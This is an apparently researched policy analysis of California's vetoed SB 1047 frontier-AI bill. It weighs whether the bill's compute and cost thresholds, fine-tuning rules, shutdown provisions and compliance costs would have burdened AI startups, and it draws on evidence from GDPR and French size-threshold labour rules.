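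| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | No figure for newer models | Almost certainly |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Probably |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | None listed | No evidence |
| Inflection | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | None listed | No evidence |

The judgment "almost certainly" is based mainly on spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, or about $109 million a day, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Much of that went on running models for customers, but a company with that budget could train a $100 million model without much difficulty. OpenAI and Google work on a similar scale. Meta also has the computing capacity, though the published estimates for its models all fall below the FLOP threshold.

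A model can be among the best without a record-size training run. Grok 4's training run remains the largest that Epoch knows of, yet Transformer reported that the model was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which had smaller runs. Some flagship models released since the veto may therefore have been exempt. A developer of an exempt model would still have been covered as soon as it trained any model above both thresholds.

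How many of the five companies were startups depends on the definition of "startup." Google and Meta clearly were not. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, had grown through private investment but had billions of dollars in funding by 2024. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, so it is the best example of a startup that SB 1047 would have regulated.

### Whether the bill would soon have covered many more

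a16z also predicted that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year". The figures behind this prediction were for other thresholds. a16z counted three models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. That number applied only to computing spent on fine-tuning a covered model. The three developers had trained these models from scratch with less than 10^26 FLOP, so none was covered.

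It then pointed out that developers had released fewer than 10 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2021 and more than 40 in 2023. The second figure matches Epoch AI's count, but 10^23 is a thousandth of the bill's threshold. On H100s at $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $140,000.

Midha expected training methods to improve until much smaller runs matched the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model, so he argued that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". Such improvements would have had the opposite effect, because a startup that matched a covered model with a tenth of the computing would have stayed below the FLOP threshold and had no obligations under the bill. His argument would have been valid against the similar-performance clause, but the Assembly had removed that clause two weeks before his interview appeared.

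a16z had a better historical comparison. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" above a fixed speed, and ordinary phones are now far faster than that. A fixed FLOP threshold could go the same way, with 10^26 becoming routine as chips improve. The cost test was the bill's protection against this, because a run that became cheap would drop out.

Training budgets have been growing fast enough to make a16z's concern reasonable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, shows spending on the largest training runs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a startup that spent $20 million on a run in 2024 would have spent $48 million in 2025 and $115 million in 2026, which is above the threshold. Few startups can increase their spending that quickly.

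Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. The median forecast assumes past trends continue. The conservative one assumes investment levels off, and the aggressive one assumes it booms and spreads across more developers.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
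| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) instead estimated the world's total supply of AI computing and divided it among models of different sizes. It forecast, with 90% confidence, that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Both forecasts show the count growing faster over time, so a16z was right about the direction.

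These are counts of models, though, and one company can release several a year. Thirty models by 2027 could easily come from fewer than ten developers. Epoch's median forecast also has only 11 models in 2030 within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run, so most of the 235 would be older or much smaller than the leading models at the time.

Neither forecast excludes models that cost less than $100 million to train, and the number excluded would depend on the price of compute. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost $140 million in 2024 and the price of compute then fell by 30% a year. By 2030 the same run would cost about $16 million, and a developer would need to use roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the $100 million threshold. Many of the models in the forecasts would then be exempt. If prices stayed at their 2024 level, nearly all of them would be covered unless the state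 agency raised the FLOP threshold.

Since the veto, prices have been closer to the flat case. Sarı's median for the newest chips more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026, which offset most of the benefit of their higher speed. The median for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in 2026, reported that H100 rental prices rose 40% as demand for AI services outran the supply of chips. So far, computing has not become cheap enough to keep the number of covered models down, at least for 16-bit training.

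But expensive computing also keeps startups out. A startup would need $150 million to train a covered model if 10^26 FLOP cost that much. If the price fell to $16 million, many more startups could afford the run, but the cost test would exempt them. A startup that spent only a few million dollars on training would not have been covered at any computing price, however many models passed 10^26 FLOP.

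### Startups that planned to train frontier models

Wiener's claim that startups would face no new burdens was still too broad. A few startups planned from the beginning to train models as large as anyone's, and they could raise the money while they had few employees. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees. That would have paid for seven training runs at the FLOP threshold, at $140 million each.

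SB 1047's pre-training duties would have begun before a company like this had a product. Google could give that work to existing departments, but a ten-person startup would have had to hire staff or outside specialists, which it could have afforded with $1 billion in the bank.

The threshold could have posed a smaller problem for some startups that never crossed it. A company might plan a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, see good results and want to continue. If the run went past 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million, the company would have a covered model without having done what the bill required before training. The enrolled text had no procedure for this case, so a careful company would have either stopped before reaching the threshold or prepared for the full duties from the start.

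## How the bill could have affected startups below the threshold

Most AI startups build products on large models that Meta, OpenAI or another big company has trained, instead of training their own. A law that made those companies more cautious could therefore have hurt startups that had no duties under it. This was the critics' best argument, because it holds even if Wiener was right about who had to comply.

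The table rates five possible effects by how directly each would have reached a startup and how good the evidence for it is.

| Possible effect | How direct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A startup takes on duties by fine-tuning a covered model | Direct | Strong, and mostly against the critics: the final text exempted almost any startup |
| Big companies stop releasing open-weight models | One step removed | Moderate: Meta and others complained, mainly about earlier drafts |
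| A startup loses a model because a court shuts it down | Two steps removed: a violation, then an order | Weak: the text allowed it, but a16z gave no example |
| Cloud companies check their customers | Direct but slight | Strong: the text limited the checks to very large customers |
| Investors mark a startup down for duties it might have one day | Least direct | Weak: general warnings only |

### Fine-tuning a covered model

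Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a startup that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become a developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. If it spent more than $10 million but used less computing than that, the fine-tuned model would have been a "covered model derivative", and the company that trained the original model would have kept the developer's duties. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software would also have been derivatives.

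A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy that a startup fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor, read literally, a derivative. This was probably a drafting error. In the bill's July 3 text, every fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold was a derivative, and the August drafters seem to have put the same cost condition into both definitions. Mowshowitz assumed that the original developer stayed responsible for cheap fine-tunes, which is likely what the drafters meant. A court could have agreed, especially as most startups combine a model with other software before selling it.

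The gap might have made the original developer's duties narrower than intended, but the startup had no developer's duties on either reading.

Suppose a company had released the weights of a covered model with 400 billion parameters, and a startup wanted to adapt it to read insurance claims. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training on a billion tokens of claims would take 6 × 400 billion × 1 billion operations, or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. At the earlier H100 example's price of $140 million per 10^26 FLOP, that would cost about $3,400. Even a hundred runs would cost only about $340,000.

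| Fine-tuning data | FLOP | Cost | Startup's status, July 3 text | Startup's status, enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | About $3,400 | Not a developer; copy is a derivative | Not a developer; copy arguably in neither category |
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | About $17 million | Not a developer; copy is a derivative | Not a developer; copy is a derivative |
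| 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | About $50 million | Developer | Developer |

The startup would need about 12.5 trillion tokens to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and few insurance startups have that much claims data. For comparison, GPT-4's original training data totaled 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited and thought were roughly right.

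At these prices 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, so in 2024 the $10 million test that the Assembly added in August would have exempted almost nobody who wasn't already exempt under the computing test. It would have protected developers if chips became cheaper, or if a state agency lowered the computing threshold in 2027 or later. Fine-tuning on this scale would still have cost about $50 million in 16-bit arithmetic, or half that in 8-bit, at the B200 prices of November 2026, although Mowshowitz had presumed that it would cost less than $10 million by January 2027.

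Startups often fine-tune a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned. Calvin explained that the August amendments also addressed this case by giving a company obligations only if its own fine-tuning reached the whole threshold, without counting the computing that others had used.

a16z had told Wiener something very different. In its August 2 letter, a16z claimed that anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law". This was wrong even under the July text that a16z was criticizing. a16z was right that the fine-tuning rule had no dollar figure and that a copy could be a derivative however little somebody had changed it. But the safety duties fell on developers, and a company that modified a model became a developer only by fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A startup that made a derivative added to the original developer's responsibilities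 and took on none of them itself.

One small exception was that a startup working as a contractor for a covered developer, for instance testing its models, would not have been allowed to stop employees from reporting dangers to the state or punish them for doing so. The July text also required contractors to tell employees about their rights and run an anonymous reporting process. The August amendments would have let contractors use the developer's process instead of running their own.

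The enrolled text would have made it difficult for big developers to pass their legal risk down to startups, because it voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation onto someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. This would have protected startups, but also given developers more reason to control what customers did with a model. *California Dreamin SB 1047 AI Innovation* (2024), an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner about the July text, advised that developers licensing a model to others would need to ensure that those customers could not retrain it to be dangerous. Startups might then have faced stricter licence terms or had to ask permission before fine-tuning. That would have inconvenienced some startups, though big developers already restrict how customers use their models.

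### Whether companies would have stopped releasing open-weight models

The more serious worry was that companies would publish fewer models for startups to fine-tune. SB 1047 would have held a company partly responsible for modified copies of its model, even though it cannot supervise what people do with the weights once they are published.

In June, the Assembly committee, which supported the bill, noted that the original developer would be responsible for a model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," it wrote. The committee estimated that OpenAI's models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, roughly one part in 65 million of the training data reported in the GPT-4 leak.

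Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight models in the United States. Meta trains them to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but anyone can download them and fine-tune the refusals away. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that if Meta had to certify that modified copies posed no unreasonable risk, its only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

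Meta itself complained but did not go quite that far. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The AI Alliance, a coalition of Meta, IBM and many startups, also objected that the bill would penalize companies for opening up their models, Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). These statements show that Meta disliked the duties, but they are weaker evidence than a decision to withhold a particular model would have been.

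Others predicted a broader decline. The *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, hosted by the R Street Institute, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model but said it would gradually phase out open-source development. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* expected that large open-source models would become hard to develop or use in California, because developers would have to prevent people from modifying them. Context Fund's founder was among the startup founders campaigning against the bill. The concern extended beyond venture firms and their startups. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on August 8 with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

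The amendments printed on August 19 partly addressed this. They kept the duties about modified copies, which Understanding AI thought could worry Meta's lawyers, but required developers to take reasonable care instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. They also excluded harms that the developer's release did not cause or materially enable. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer. If a criminal stripped the safeguards from a Llama model but could have used any of several others, Meta would have had a good defense.

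The defense fails when a model is much better than the alternatives at something dangerous. Before releasing such a model, a company would still have had to consider what people could do by fine-tuning it, and it could not have recalled the weights if it misjudged this. A careful company might well have kept the model private. Understanding AI noted that some supporters thought the bill should work this way.

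Meta could also have kept its models exempt by staying below the thresholds. Its largest model at the time, Llama 3.1-405B, was already exempt by Epoch AI's estimate. Startups could have kept using it and every other open-weight model then available. They could have lost access to later models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and how much that would have hurt them depends on how much better those models would have been than the best exempt ones.

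It is hard to say how many startups relied on open-weight models in 2024. Bloomberg Law reported that many small startups built on them because they could not afford to train their own, and that people had downloaded Meta's model more than a million times. That count includes downloads by students, hobbyists and big companies, and can include several by the same startup. a16z said that open-source models were cheaper and easier to get than closed ones, but did not say how many of its portfolio companies used them.

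If American companies had held back their largest models, startups might have turned to foreign ones. In the same letter, a16z argued against burdening American developers by warning that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models. That warning also implies that startups would have had an alternative, although some customers would not accept a product built on a Chinese model.

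This is the most plausible way for SB 1047 to have harmed startups that it did not regulate, but it is a poor reason to leave California. If Meta had stopped publishing weights, a startup in Austin would have lost them too. Moving would have helped only if a developer released a model under a licence that excluded companies based in California. Such an exclusion was conceivable, since Meta had refused to offer a multimodal model in the European Union, as House Science Committee Democrats pointed out in their letter. Still, weights are easy to copy across a state line, and keeping them from Californian startups would have done little to stop a criminal from misusing them.

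### Losing access to a model

A startup that pays for access to a covered model can lose its product overnight if the model goes offline. a16z warned that startups would lose their products this way if the attorney general ordered a developer to shut a model down.

Under the July text, only a court could have ordered a model to be shut down or deleted, and only if the model had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

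The August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion. Calvin presented this as bringing the bill closer to ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. The enrolled text still allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could have ordered a shutdown. It also dropped the July text's express requirement of harm or imminent risk for such an order and kept a similar requirement only for certain fines. a16z's concern therefore still applied, although a judge would have had to find the danger serious enough to justify cutting off every customer.

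A developer might also have shut down a model on its own initiative, since the bill required its safety protocol to describe when it would do so. The enrolled text required the developer to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, but did not mention the businesses that depended on the model.

The effect of a shutdown on a startup would have depended on where its model ran. If the startup sent its customers' questions to the developer's servers, it would have had to switch to a competing model and perhaps redo its fine-tuning. If it ran downloaded weights on its own computers, it could have kept using them. a16z disputed this because the July definition of a full shutdown included "a covered model" without requiring that the developer control it. But the same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and derivatives counted only if the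 developer controlled them. The enrolled text settled the point by applying the control requirement to covered models as well.

Startups already face the risk that a supplier will withdraw a model or raise its price, and sensible ones make sure they can switch to another. A shutdown order would have created the same problem, but less often and more suddenly. Like the loss of open weights, it would have affected customers in every state.

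### Renting computing power

Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify their largest customers and ask about their plans. They would also have had to record how those customers paid, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the computers the customers were using.

Few clusters met the bill's minimum of 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic or about 50,000 in 8-bit. A startup could have avoided the checks by renting from a smaller provider.

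Even at a large provider, the checks would have applied only to customers using enough computing to train a covered model. In the H100 example, that means about 70 million chip-hours for a new model or 21 million for a fine-tuned one. A startup that rented 500 H100s continuously for a year would use 4.4 million. But the bill did not specify the period over which an operator should add up a customer's use, and after five years this startup would have passed 21 million. Because a first violation could have brought a fine of up to $50,000, a cautious operator might have decided to question every customer. Even then, a startup would only have had to fill out a slightly longer form, since companies already give most of this information when they open an account and enter a credit card number.

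An earlier pricing rule could have done more damage. The July text required cluster operators, and developers that sold access to covered models, to publish uniform prices. It allowed cluster operators to give free or discounted access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers, but did not mention startups. Cloud companies commonly give young startups free credits in the hope of keeping them as customers, and their lawyers could reasonably have wondered whether this would still be legal. Uniform prices might have helped startups by stopping larger customers from negotiating better deals, but some startups evidently didn't think this benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Calvin reported that Wiener removed the rule after startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences.

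### What investors might have expected

Venture investors value a startup based on what it may become, so a law that could hurt the startup later can lower its valuation now. a16z told Wiener that the bill's thresholds would "soon cover a large number of startups", and *Open Letter*, which urged a veto, warned of a chilling effect on investment and small business. Neither estimated how large the effect would be.

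The chance of being covered later would have mattered much to an investor in a startup below the threshold only if the investor thought coverage both fairly likely and very expensive. To take invented figures, suppose an investor values a startup at $50 million, gives it a 2% chance of ever training a covered model, and expects the law to cost it $20 million if it does. The expected cost is $400,000, less than 1% of the startup's value. With a 10% chance and a cost of $50 million, the expected cost rises to $5 million, or a tenth of the value.

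Venture firms make their money from a few huge successes, and those are the companies most likely to be covered by the bill, so averages are misleading here. But a startup able to spend more than $100 million on one training run would usually be worth billions, and a $20 million burden would be 1% of a $2 billion company.

Many founders hope to sell to a company like Google. SB 1047 would have made little difference to the sale price, since the acquisition would not have brought the startup's small models under the bill, and the buyer would already have had people handling compliance. The version the legislature passed would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable, but only if they had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability.

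Investors could also have held back because they misunderstood the bill. Funding could have fallen if enough of them wrongly believed that the bill would regulate any startup that modified a covered model. Legal advice should have limited this. Foley & Lardner wrote that many developers would not be affected, and suggested fine-tuning an existing model as one way to stay below the thresholds. But legal expertise did not always prevent the mistake, since a16z's chief legal officer signed the letter in which the firm made it.

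## What compliance would have cost, and how other rules affected startup investment

We found no published estimate of what it would cost a developer to comply with SB 1047, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, though one may exist. Investors who worried that a startup might one day face such duties therefore had to guess both how likely that was and how large the burden would be. Estimates for other rules suggest the paperwork would have been a small expense for any company able to pay for a $100 million training run, but the costs of security, testing and lawsuits are harder to estimate.

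### What a covered developer would have paid for

SB 1047, as enrolled, would have made a covered developer spend money on at least five things. The last column is a rough judgment of how much of each expense would have been new.

| Expense | What the bill required | Would the developer have paid anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protecting the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, before training began | Partly, since stolen weights are also a commercial loss |
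| Testing | Testing the model and the risks of modified copies, and keeping records that let others repeat the tests | Mostly, if it already tested for dangerous abilities |
| Audit | Hiring an independent auditor every year from 2026 | Probably not |
| Staff time | Putting senior people in charge of the protocol, reviewing it yearly, and running an anonymous reporting channel for employees | Partly |
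| Legal advice | Redacting and publishing documents, preparing the yearly statement, and reporting incidents within 72 hours | Mostly not |

SB 1047 also included some smaller, fussy duties on reporting and record-keeping. A developer would have had to send monthly updates to any employee who reported a problem anonymously, and show the reports to its directors every quarter. It would also have had to keep its protocol and test records for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

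Wiener argued that the large labs had already promised the White House they would do safety testing, so his bill mostly turned that promise into a duty. The sponsors of SB 53 made a similar argument for their lighter bill a year later. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Encode (2025) and its co-signers called the requirements "minimal" compared to what companies already did voluntarily, but gave no cost figure for developers. The argument is a good one for Google or OpenAI, but most of the cost would have been new to a startup training its first covered model.

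a16z made the same distinction from the other side. Large companies have "armies of lawyers", it wrote, while startups must pay outside counsel. It also pointed out that auditors had no standard benchmarks for AI safety to check a company against. The bill left a state agency to write rules for audits, so the first auditors might have had to rely heavily on their own judgment. They also faced penalties of their own for knowingly or recklessly breaking the rules, and would presumably have charged for that risk.

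a16z had another complaint that the final text answered. It feared that competitors could get hold of confidential audit reports through a public records request. The enrolled text exempted both the reports and the safety protocols from such requests, and let companies black out trade secrets in the published versions.

Delay might have cost more than any of this. Releasing a leading model a month late could easily lose a company more in sales than it would spend on lawyers in a year. But as Wiener stressed, a developer would not have needed a licence or the state's permission to release a model, so it would have had to wait only for its own tests.

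### Estimates for other rules

The closest comparison is a federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies with very large models or computing clusters would have had to report to the bureau every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart 2025) calculates that this is 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California used for lawyers, each company would have spent about $33,500 a year.

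Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, guessed that a company might spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Neither Wan's guess nor the chatbots' estimates deserve much weight. The official figure is uncertain too, because agencies often rely on their own analysts' judgment for these estimates, and government auditors have found some that were far too high and others that were far too low.

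Other published figures are for much broader laws. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would cost $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act would add 6% to 10% to the cost of developing a "high-risk" system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates for the same law of up to €400,000, or as much as 17% of development costs.

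The table compares the dollar figures with a $100 million training run and a $3 million funding round. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) found in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* that the median US technology deal in 2017 and 2018 was $3 million. Their figure covers every stage of funding, so it is only a stand-in for the size of a seed round, a startup's first substantial investment.

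| Estimate | Cost | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $3 million round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, official hours at a lawyer's wage | $33,500 a year | 0.03% | 1% |
| Federal reporting rule, Wan's guess | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | 0.6% to 0.8% | 19% to 27% |
| AB 1018, language models' estimate | $200,000 to $600,000 a year on average | 0.2% to 0.6% | 7% to 20% |
| EU AI Act, high estimate | €400,000 (roughly $450,000) | About 0.5% | About 15% |

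There is little reason to expect the European percentages to hold for a $100 million training run, because writing a safety protocol does not take ten times as long when a model takes ten times as many chips to train. Applying the percentages directly would give much larger figures, such as a cost of $17 million at 17%.

SB 1047 required much more than the federal rule's quarterly reports and would probably have cost much more to comply with. In an invented example that leaves out major security upgrades, a developer hires ten people for the work at $400,000 each and spends another $2 million on auditors, outside testers and lawyers. The $6 million total would be 6% of the cost of a $100 million training run, and about 1.2% of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4.

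The same $6 million is twice the $3 million round, but a company that has raised only $3 million would never have had to pay it.

Complying with SB 53 should cost less than complying with SB 1047 would have. The law firm ZwillGen lists the SB 1047 provisions that SB 53 left out: safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the shutdown capability, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties based on computing cost. The RAISE Act now has the same scope as SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and both laws count a frontier developer as "large" only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

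### Penalties and damages

The enrolled text of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a penalty for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For later violations, the limit would have been 30%. Those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing, and $49 million and $147 million for one as expensive as Grok 4.

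These penalties would have applied only from January 2026, and only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company would not have owed the 10% penalty just for filing its yearly statement late. Fortune (2024) credited Anthropic with amendments clarifying that a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public. That is close, but the enrolled text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat, and the attorney general could have sought an injunction without showing harm or an imminent threat.

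The attorney general could also have recovered legal fees, damages and punitive damages, and the bill did not cap damages. In a lawsuit over a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, the bill's threshold for critical harm, the $10 million penalty would have been small compared with the damages. Damages of that size could have bankrupted even a startup that could afford to train a covered model.

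SB 53 has much smaller fines. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

### Whether SB 1047 added to existing liability

Because victims could already sue developers, Wiener described the liability in his bill as "profoundly smaller" than under existing law. a16z replied that existing liability was limited because a contract usually governs the use of software. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision on a rule that generally stops parties to a contract from suing for negligence over purely financial losses.

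The rule matters for some kinds of harm. A bank that loses money because of a model's bad forecasts will probably have to rely on its contract with the developer to recover the money. But if someone uses a model to shut down a hospital's power supply and patients die, their families have no contract with the developer and their loss is not purely financial. SB 1047 was mostly about cases like the hospital one, so a16z's legal point did little to show that developers were safe from lawsuits over catastrophes.

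a16z was on firmer ground about the duties themselves. Ordinary negligence law does not require a company to hire an auditor or publish a safety protocol, and it does not fine anyone a share of their computing costs. a16z also objected that the duties began before a developer had sold anything, whereas product liability generally starts when a company sells or distributes a defective product.

Under the enrolled text, the bill's duties would have added to those under other laws without limiting anyone's existing rights. A covered developer could therefore have faced lawsuits from both victims and the attorney general over the same disaster. Victims' lawyers might also have used the developer's published protocol to argue that it had ignored its own rules. Wiener's comparison with existing law is misleading because the bill would have increased covered developers' liability, though he was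 right that it would have added none for a startup without a covered model.

Wiener also wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". But under the final bill, a violation that caused a single injury could have been enough for a penalty.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator had written that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim was based on a clause that required a company officer to sign the yearly certification under penalty of perjury. As a16z quoted it in August 2024, the certification had to describe the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" that the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent them.

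Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z accepted most of this but worried that an officer has to decide which risks are worth mentioning, and a prosecutor might later call an omission deliberate. It expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable risk, which would have made the documents longer and less useful.

The August 19 amendments removed the perjury clause but didn't save companies any work. The officer still had to assess the same harms and risks, and also explain how they had checked that the company was complying. Y Combinator's version of the claim was wrong both before and after the amendments, although a founder who heard it from an investor might reasonably have been frightened.

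### Venture investment after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can reduce startup investment comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. This privacy law applies to companies of any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR enforcement began. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the United States from the change in the EU over the same period. If investors everywhere became more cautious in 2018, the subtraction should remove most of that effect. The method works only if venture deals in the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did in their data until about May 2018.

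The 2018 paper used 21,726 deals from July 2017 to September 2018. It found that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell 17.6% and the average deal size fell 39.6%. Companies up to three years old had 19% fewer deals, while those between three and nine years old showed no clear drop. The size of the effect depended on the statistical model, and a simpler one put the overall fall in deals at 9%.

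A later version covered January 2014 to April 2019 and found a larger effect. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), monthly deals fell 26.1% relative to the United States, and 30.3% for companies up to three years old. The drop was largest in the first six months.

Jia and colleagues warned that their estimates might overstate the damage if investors moved money from Europe to America. If each place had 100 deals and ten moved from the EU to the US, the EU would lose 10% of its deals, but the gap between the two would be 20%. The later version of the paper reduced this concern by finding similar results when it compared the EU with the rest of the world, though some of the money could have moved there too.

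The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports in its abstract "considerably lesser effects" between the law's adoption in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018 than after it. If investors had treated SB 1047 the same way, most of the reaction would have come when its duties and penalties took effect, well after the legislature's vote.

In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared American and EU investors. They found that American investors led 20.63% fewer EU deals per month after enforcement began. Deals by EU investors fell by an estimated 12.98%, but that result was not statistically significant and could easily have been chance. American investors also joined more deals that a European investor led. This suggests that distant investors are quicker to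 pull back from an unfamiliar law. Many investors in Californian startups work a short drive away, so they would have had less reason to pull back.

### Apps that never appeared

GDPR also gives some support to the forecast that founders would start fewer companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when enforcement began, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

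Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The missing new apps were a bigger loss, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to release it.

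This study has a weaker design than the venture studies. GDPR applied to any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever it was made, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison and relied mainly on changes over time. The number of new apps had begun to fall before May 2018, perhaps because developers expected the law or for other reasons. Apple's store saw a similar fall, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to be the cause.

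An app is also much easier to abandon than a company. One person can build several apps in a year, so a 47% fall in new apps does not imply a similar fall in new startups.

### Companies that stay below a threshold

Like SB 1047 and unlike most of GDPR, one French labour law has a size threshold. Once a company in France has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and meet several other requirements. An unusually large number of French companies stop just short of 50 employees.

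*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses patents to study how rules that apply only above a certain company size affect innovation. Companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate than the general pattern would predict. Their innovation also responded less when demand for their exports rose, as if growth had become less attractive. The paper's economic model estimates that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.7%.

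The rules discouraged only minor improvements and had no negative effect on the most original patents, probably because a company with a big idea expects to grow far past 50 employees and can absorb the cost.

Some AI developers might likewise have stayed just below the threshold. With the hypothetical compliance cost of $6 million, a company planning a $103 million training run would have had reason to trim it to $99 million, but one planning a $300 million run would have been unlikely to give up two thirds of its training to save $6 million. The threshold would therefore have distorted decisions mainly just above $100 million. France has many companies with about 50 employees, but very few startups anywhere have a training budget near $100 million.

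### How much of this evidence applies to SB 1047

An event study would be more direct, comparing investment just before and just after news such as the Assembly's vote on August 28, 2024, or the veto a month later. No event study of SB 1047 appears to exist, nor does any research from 2025 or 2026 on how state AI laws affected startup funding. An event study would be difficult because startup shares do not trade daily, and a deal that closed in September may have been under negotiation since June.

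The biggest problem with applying the European results is that SB 1047 would have covered far fewer companies than GDPR. If five of the roughly 850 Californian AI startups in NVCA's 2024 count had covered models, each startup normally made one deal a year, and the covered companies' deals fell by 26.1%, as deals did after GDPR, California would lose 1.3 deals out of 850, or about 0.15%. Even this estimate is too high, because Google and Meta are among the five companies likely to have trained such models, and neither raises venture capital.

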